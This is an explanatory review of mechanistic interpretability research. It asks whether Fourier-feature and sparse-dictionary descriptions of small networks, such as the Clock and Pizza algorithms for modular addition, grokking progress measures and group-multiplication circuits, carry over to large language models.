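# Whether Fourier and dictionary descriptions of small neural networks generalise to large language models

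## What is a circuit description, and what would it mean for one to carry over?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs, by examining the network's internals. People choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets its numerical weights, and no one writes down the procedure those weights carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering this procedure to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The result of such work is a circuit description, an account of what information a network holds at each stage and which of its parts combine that information into an answer.

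Nearly complete circuit descriptions exist only for very small networks. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network of 24 neurons and 3,216 weights that does modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 67. The network does this using a handful of periodic waves. There are only 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible inputs, so a researcher can check an explanation against all of them.

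Nobody can do that for a large language model, because its possible inputs are more or less all text. Elhage and colleagues confined their first study to networks of at most two layers, when the language model GPT-3 already had 96. Pearce and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to apply their techniques to the largest models. Anthropic, which builds some of those models, introduces its interpretability research on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". People rely on the large models, so much of the practical value of the small-network results depends on whether any of them hold at the larger scale.

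### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. (Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999.) For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

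Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies some of the information from those positions into the residual stream at the current position. In a prompt such as "6+8=", the model has to produce an answer at the final token, and only attention can bring information about the 6 and the 8 there.

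The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It contains thousands of hidden units, called MLP neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Llama and many other recent models use a gated version, in which the neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them first passed through a smooth function. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the two may mean different things.

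After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model gets "6+8=" right if the token "14" has the highest logit.

### Features, circuits and two ways of describing them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction or a low-dimensional subspace. If the residual stream has a large component along some direction whenever the number in the prompt is even, and a small one whenever it is odd, then that direction represents evenness. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carry out one computation, such as the heads and neurons that compute "14" from "6" and "8". Fourier and dictionary descriptions both explain circuits in terms of features. For a Fourier description, a researcher proposes a mathematical family of features in advance, whereas for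 a dictionary description, an algorithm learns a list of features from the model's activations.

A Fourier description can place the numbers 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The number n then sits at an angle of 2πn/10 radians, with coordinates cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). If two activations in a network follow these two values as n changes, they form a Fourier feature of period 10. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. For 8 + 6, the angles are 288 and 216 degrees, which add up to 504 degrees. That is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. The result is the ones digit of 14 because each full turn subtracts 10 from the sum.

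The period T is how far n must move before the feature repeats. For the numbers 0 to p−1, researchers often give the frequency k instead, where T = p/k. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all land on the same point of a circle with period 10. A second circle with period 100 would separate them, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. Several circles together can identify a number more reliably than any one of them.

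A Fourier description explains a network as operations on a small set of these features. It must include the operations as well as the features, because a network that represents angles only by their cosines and sines cannot add the angles directly. Since cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, the network must either compute these products or work without them.

Dictionary descriptions have a different motivation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time. A single neuron would then respond to a mixture of unrelated features, and the way to separate them is to learn a sparse dictionary, a list of more directions than there are dimensions.

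The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. Write x for one activation vector. The encoder computes f = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and f has many more entries than x. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of f gives the strength of the matching feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

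‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises having many features active, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The columns of D are held to a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and stretching D. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongly active and try to name it. The loss rewards only good reconstruction from few features, and does not require the model itself to compute with the directions in D.

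A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. A researcher can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place and trace how one feature feeds another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss sums the reconstruction errors of all the layers and again adds a penalty on active features. With the largest version for an 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms either, so they check their circuits by changing individual features and seeing whether the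 rest of the model responds as predicted.

The amount of superposition in MLP neurons came into dispute in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that appear to have many functions. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found two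 unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Two papers weaken the claim that there is no alternative to a dictionary. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and reports that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is far more pressure to compress, but not in the neurons. Both papers leave open whether a trained dictionary describes a model correctly.

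### Three kinds of evidence

Anyone can propose a feature or a circuit. To test the proposal, researchers mostly rely on probes, ablation and patching.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a Fourier feature of period T in Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model prompts of the form "a+b=" and recording the residual stream h at the last token. They then fitted one linear function of h to cos(2π(a+b)/T) and another to sin(2π(a+b)/T). If both functions fit well, together they give the sum's position on a circle of period T.

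A probe can find information in an activation that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network stores the identity of the number 8 only to copy it. A number's identity determines whether it is even, so a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to report evenness from that activation even if no later layer uses evenness. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, say that probing leaves unresolved whether and how a model uses the information present in it.

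Researchers often look for periodic structure by applying a Fourier transform to a model's number embeddings and checking for peaks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a peak at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off the remainder of n after division by T. The peak shows that the average embedding differs between remainders, but the embeddings of numbers with the same remainder can still be so widely scattered that the groups overlap.

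Ablation means removing a component's activity and seeing what the model can no longer do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that selects some of its MLP blocks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss on text by only 2.9%, so most of those weak activations matter little, at least for average text. Ablation is much more informative about whether a model depends on a component than about what that component contributes. A large drop in performance can also come from putting the network into a state that did not occur in training.

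Patching lets a researcher predict a particular wrong answer, whereas ablation usually lets them predict only that something will break. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. Suppose the first prompt is "six months after October" and the second is "two months after April", which should give June. If a small part of the residual stream carries the starting month, copying just that part from the first run into the second should make the model answer December, two months after October. Feucht and colleagues do this with a subspace of a few dimensions. Let the columns of a matrix R be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and let h and h′ be the activations on the receiving and the donor prompt. The patched activation is h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh), which replaces what lies inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. If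 the model then answers December, the result is hard to explain unless later layers use what the subspace holds.

### Four things that could carry over

Given a good description of a small network, at least four separate things might hold for a large language model:

- The representation: the large model encodes the same kind of features, such as numbers or months on a circle.
- The algorithm: it takes the same steps with those features, such as adding two angles and reading off the result.
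- The implementation: the same sort of parts do the work, such as groups of MLP neurons that each handle one period.
- The method of analysis: Fourier transforms, dictionaries, probes and patching give correct and informative answers on the large model, whatever those answers turn out to be.

Part of a circuit description can carry over to a large model without the rest. When Llama-3.1-8B is given the question "What month is six months after August?", its activations at the word "August" place the months on a circle, much as small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on one. Feucht and colleagues found that the model then treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the machinery it also uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than turning the twelve-month circle by six places. When they patched the intermediate state into an unrelated addition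 prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

The circular representation carried over, but the modular algorithm did not. The implementation partly matched. The paper traces the addition to 28 MLP neurons in one layer, which fall into clusters by period. The neurons in Pearce and colleagues' tiny network also group by frequency, but the periods in Llama suit base 10 and are unrelated to twelve. The method worked well, since Fourier probes and patching exposed the difference.

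Small networks can also share a representation but use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer networks on the same modular addition task. Both arranged the numbers on circles, but one added the angles while the other averaged the two points and computed the answer from the midpoint. Finding a circle in a language model is therefore little evidence of what the model does with it.

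Researchers who expect circuits to recur across networks often appeal to the universality hypothesis, which Sawant and Krejčí state as the premise that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. They note that if nothing like this were true, every network might need to be explained from scratch. But a one-layer network trained only on sums modulo 67 is not similar to a language model trained on a large part of the internet, and neither is its training data. So even if the hypothesis is true, it does not cover this case, and each of the four kinds of carrying over needs its own evidence from language models.

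## How do a few frequencies explain a small network that does modular addition?

One of the most complete circuit descriptions of any transformer is of a one-layer network that adds two numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced the network's computation from input to output and found that it places each number on a few circles, adds the angles and reads off the result. Zhong and colleagues later called this procedure the Clock algorithm.

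The network takes three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and its answer comes from the residual stream at "=", which has 128 dimensions. Its single layer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

### From two numbers to an answer

The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input marks 51 as the number after 50. The network learns the order in its embeddings. For a few frequencies k, the embedding of a number a has components that follow cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so each of these frequencies places a on a circle. The frequencies that matter in this network are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth appears in the embeddings, but later parts of the network make little use of it.

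To add the angles, the network needs the cosine and sine of w(a+b):

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right is a function of a multiplied by a function of b. Attention can form such products because a head multiplies the vector it copies from each position by the weight it gives that position. In this network, the weight that each head at "=" gives to a is close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the heads copy vectors that oscillate at the same frequency as their weights, so their output contains the products. The other two have weights that add up to about one, and they mainly strengthen all five frequencies in the residual stream.

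The MLP neurons also contribute products, although a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs together. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and |x| rises on both sides of zero, much as x² does. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (x+y)² = x² + 2xy + y². He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this idea on a two-layer network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with |x| or x², and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used x or x³, which have no part symmetric around zero, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

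In the transformer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a second-degree polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Together the neurons hold cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each of the five frequencies, and the output weights turn these into a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This last step requires no further multiplication of activations. Each c has its own output, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. Adding up the frequencies gives

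score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

### Why one frequency is not enough

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, a+b−c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at any frequency. But with frequency 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 scores cos(2π·112/113) = 0.998.

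With exact arithmetic, 17 would still have the highest score, but training rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability, which requires a clear gap between the logits. To get a gap of 10 from frequency 1, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500. That would take large weights, and the training used weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. Any other single frequency has the same problem. With frequency 14, the near-miss is 25 instead of 18, because 25 is 8 more than 17 and 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

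Using several frequencies solves the problem because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ from one frequency to another. The table shows the scores of four candidate answers to 50 + 80, assuming for simplicity that all the frequencies have equal strength.

| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
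| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The neighbour 18 now has a strongly negative score. The next-highest scores after the answer's are 2.59, for 33 and 1, which are both 16 away from the answer. A gap of 10 now needs a multiplier of only about 4.

Experiments agree with this arithmetic. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed all but one, two or three circles from a small network. The network could not do the task with one circle and had a high loss with two, but its loss was close to zero with three. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) removed frequencies one at a time from a network that used six. Accuracy was still 100% with four left, then fell to 87.3% with three, 28.3% with two and 6.2%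 with one.

### The evidence for the description

Nanda and colleagues first used Fourier transforms to look for periodic structure, and found that nearly everything in the network is sparse in frequency. If the logits are written as a sum of two-dimensional waves in a and b, only 20 components are significantly large, four for each of the five key frequencies. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of the ten cosine and sine directions for those frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

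They then checked how well the formulas fit. Along each of the ten directions, the neuron activations should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explain between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The full score formula, with only the five strengths fitted, explains 95% of the variance in the logits. This is a demanding test because the formula has to match 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs.

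Ablation shows that the network depends on these components. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in the neuron activations. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

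The description leaves out 5% of the logits' variance and fits 79 neurons poorly, but the ablations suggest that most of what it leaves out is noise, at least for this task. The frequencies and the fit also vary between networks. Four more runs from different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which differed between runs. In networks with a different amount of training data, number of layers or modulus, the formula mostly explained between 84% and 99% of the logits' variance. The exception was a network trained on 80% of the pairs, which used two frequencies. The formula explained only 64% of its logits' variance, even though the network answered almost every test pair correctly.

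The same solution appears in quite different architectures. Rangamani's network was recurrent, so it read the tokens one at a time and carried a single state vector forward. It had no attention to form products, yet it learned addition modulo 113 with six frequencies. Its final state contained cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with errors of at most about 2%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined a network less like the original. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from a random one, and this one had to draw the letter that stood for the sum of two other letters, modulo 23. With one fixed image per letter, the model used four frequencies, and the trigonometric identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the relevant activations. With 256 handwriting samples per letter, it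 needed an extra MLP sublayer before attention to sort the images into letters, and it then reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. The circles were clear in the early denoising steps, which determined the letter to be drawn, and faded in the later ones.

### What the circuit revealed about grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's test accuracy long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues' transformer soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on the pairs held out for testing. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to have learned the rule at about that point.

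Once they knew the final circuit, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the sudden improvement:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key-frequency terms of the sum remain in the logits. It falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to do the task.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it had previously memorised.

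For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while training and test loss hardly moved. The circuit was forming, but what remained of the memorised solution still caused errors on unseen pairs. Test loss dropped only after pass 9,400, as weight decay removed the rest of that solution.

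Researchers can use these measures only after someone has found the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from the finished mechanism and apply retroactively. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also occurs under narrower conditions than the circuit does. It needs limited training data and some pressure against memorising. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised straight away when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and they did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. In a separate test on five-digit addition, a transformer grokked when it had only 700 examples, but not when it received new problems at every step. All the modular-addition networks that generalised with weight decay learned some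 version of the Fourier algorithm, whether or not they had grokked. A language model could therefore contain such a circuit without having gone through a sudden transition.

### Why sines and cosines suit this task

Modular addition has a symmetry. Adding 1 to a always adds 1 to the answer, with 0 following 112. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 to a number rotates its point by the same angle, w = 2πk/113, wherever it started. In complex numbers, this shift multiplies e^(iwa) by the fixed phase e^(iw). The shift does not mix frequencies, so a network can handle each one separately. Most other ways of representing the numbers lack this property.

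*The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 paper, finds similar waves in transformers that multiply modulo a prime, but these waves follow a different ordering of the numbers. With a prime modulus, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number g, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the paper's analysis sorts the numbers by exponent, the embeddings show waves that a researcher could easily miss in the usual order, with four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes.

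If the modulus is not prime, some non-zero numbers have no multiplicative inverse, and the symmetry no longer holds. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on multiplication with such a modulus appears to divide the inputs into classes and use a Fourier mechanism within each one. The descriptions of these mechanisms account for a large part of the logits, but no single set of waves describes the whole task.

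### Why training finds them

That a Fourier solution exists does not explain why training arrives at it. He and colleagues address this with a simplified network that has no attention and squares its neurons' inputs. After training, each neuron has one frequency. Its input weights follow cos(wa + φ) and its output weights follow cos(wc + ψ), where φ and ψ are phases, the starting positions of the two waves. The phases are aligned, with ψ = 2φ. Such a neuron adds to the score of c an amount proportional to

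cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful one, and the only one that does not depend on φ. If many neurons share a frequency but have phases spread evenly around the circle, the useful terms add up and the others cancel. Pearce and colleagues had found the same doubled rotation in a hand-built network with only five neurons. The factor in front, which is absent from the Clock formula, leaves smaller false peaks at twice a and twice b even when the cancellation is perfect, as He and colleagues prove. For 50 + 80, these would be at 100 and 47.

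To explain how neurons get there, He and colleagues follow the start of training. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and let D = 2φ − ψ be their misalignment. While the weights are small, the frequencies barely affect one another, and each follows

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

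where p is the modulus. Training also pushes D towards zero. A frequency that is large and well aligned grows faster, and growth speeds up its alignment in turn. Small initial advantages therefore become decisive, and one frequency comes to dominate the neuron.

Ding and colleagues had already found a similar pattern across a whole embedding. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived training, with a correlation of 0.85, but networks occasionally revived frequencies that had started near zero. More frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions. In He and colleagues' wide network, with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, all 11 possible frequencies survived somewhere in the network. The number of frequencies thus depends on the network's size and training, while the use of waves seems more stable.

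He and colleagues assume the Fourier basis from the outset and show what happens within it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the basis from the training data. For modular addition, they find that the first steps of learning depend mainly on the joint distribution of the second number and the answer, given the first number. When the first number is x, the answer is the second number shifted by x, so this distribution is a table of shifts. All the shift tables have the same eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves. Learning therefore splits into one nearly independent process for each frequency.

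In this account, a wave survives only if it grows faster than weight decay shrinks the weights, and most neurons fade away because they don't grow fast enough. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving 10% of the training pairs random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers and failed on the test pairs. With moderate weight decay, it learned the rule and ignored the wrong answers. With more, it didn't learn at all.

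Both theories assume small initial weights and describe two-layer networks, mainly early in training. Their derivations also use the complete set of input pairs, although Wang and colleagues estimate the error from using a sample. The theories do much to explain why a small network learns Fourier features, but they do not cover deep transformers trained on text.

### What makes modular addition a special case

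A researcher can check the formula on every input, as with Pearce and colleagues' smaller network. With a language model, they can check only a sample of prompts, and must also decide which prompts count as the same task.

The network also does nothing except modular addition, so deleting everything outside the key frequencies was a clean test that could not disrupt any other task. In a language model, the same neurons and dimensions may also be needed for grammar, facts or other kinds of arithmetic, so a similar deletion could damage those abilities without showing much about how the model adds. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their small network took a great deal of manual work to analyse.

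The exact symmetry may be the hardest condition to reproduce. In the training data for modular addition, every number plays the same role, and shifting one input always shifts the answer. In text, some numbers are far more common than others, and adding 1 to a date or a price usually makes a true sentence false. Ordinary sums also do not wrap around at a fixed modulus. If a language model represents numbers with waves, the symmetry that explains the small network's waves cannot be the whole reason.

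## Do small networks agree with one another?

If small networks trained on the same task solve it in different ways, an explanation of one is weak evidence of how another works, let alone how a language model works. Networks that do modular addition differ in which frequencies they use and how many. Zhong and colleagues found that they can differ even more, by using different algorithms.

### The Clock and the Pizza

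*The Clock and the Pizza* describes one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm. Another had constant attention, so its heads gave every token the same weight and could not form products of the two inputs. It learned what the paper calls the Pizza algorithm.

Both algorithms start by placing a and b at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59. The Pizza algorithm then averages the two points. Their midpoint is

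cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative value puts the midpoint on the opposite side. The second factor is a direction at half the angle of the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each possible answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc around its line, and the network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

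To do that, the MLP must double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for a candidate answer c ends up with a factor that the Clock's score lacks:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines a and b | Multiplies their coordinates | Averages their points |
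| Score for c, at one frequency | cos(w(a+b−c)) | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| × cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The extra factor is a weakness because opposite numbers have the same midpoint whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. With a single circle, the Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right.

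Zhong and colleagues used two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. In the Pizza algorithm it does, because only the average of the two embeddings matters. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a−b, relative to its overall variation. They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

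Whether a network learned the Pizza or the Clock algorithm depended on how much of its attention was constant and how much ordinary. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, and there was a fairly sharp switch to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of ordinary attention, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. It is therefore hard to predict which algorithm a language model would learn, since language models have ordinary attention but are also very wide.

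Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The test is strict, requiring the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to follow single waves almost perfectly, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one direction fails. But some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those unexplained. The lower pass rate in deeper networks is a reason for caution about applying these descriptions to language models, which have dozens of layers.

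### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Zhong and colleagues computed the MLP's output for every possible input to confirm that it doubles angles. This shows what the MLP does but not how. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard, under which a good explanation should yield a short proof of how accurate the network is.

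The proof comes from a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound but a very long proof, while a bound of 0% takes no computation but is useless. Better explanations give higher bounds with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging such work, notes that this tests accuracy and simplicity together.

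Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. These networks have one attention head, which gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Their true average accuracy was 99.92%, and proving it by brute force took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treated the parts of the network separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that relied more on the explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

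The main obstacle to proof was noise: each part of a network deviates slightly from its description. Unless we know how these deviations combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. The worst-case error grows quickly with the number of parts, so this standard of proof would be very hard to meet for a language model.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied it to networks with constant attention that add modulo 59. By this standard, the earlier work had not explained the MLP at all, because checking every input is the brute-force proof. They found that the neurons for one frequency behave like the rectangles in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. As in He and colleagues' network, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase φ, and the phases are spread roughly evenly. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral,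 which has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn of φ. It produces the doubled angle that earlier work had only observed.

This account makes it possible to bound the MLP's error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of neurons. The bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70 of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. A bound below 1 means that the explanation has captured something, but the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the proof leaves most of the approximation's accuracy unexplained. It also covers only the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole network. Of the 151 trained networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and most of those fitted the account well.

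Yip and colleagues also found the two algorithms hard to tell apart. Constant attention should have made the network they studied most closely a Pizza network, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. When they kept only the part of each ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which is positive for the correct answer where the Pizza score is weak. The Pizza factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is roughly 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a−b)). If the extra term has a strength of 0.42, the combined factor stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 instead of falling to zero, and the scores look much more like the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had also seen circles with doubled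 frequencies, but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. A network can thus use the Pizza algorithm and still produce Clock-like outputs, so a good fit to the logits doesn't show which algorithm produced them.

### Two accounts of the same group networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every combination can be undone. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to combine these rearrangements and came to different conclusions about how the networks work.

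*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the Clock algorithm. In this account, the network uses a representation, which assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation through the angle wa and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

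Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on S₅. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. They then examined seven groups and two architectures, with four random starts for each combination. All the networks appeared to use the same general algorithm, but they learned different representations and different numbers of them. The researchers called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

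*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains the same kind of network using cosets instead of matrix multiplication. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element. One example in S₅ is the set of all rearrangements that send object 1 to position 3. In this account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron fires and raises the scores of answers outside the coset. With enough such neurons, only the correct answer keeps a high score.

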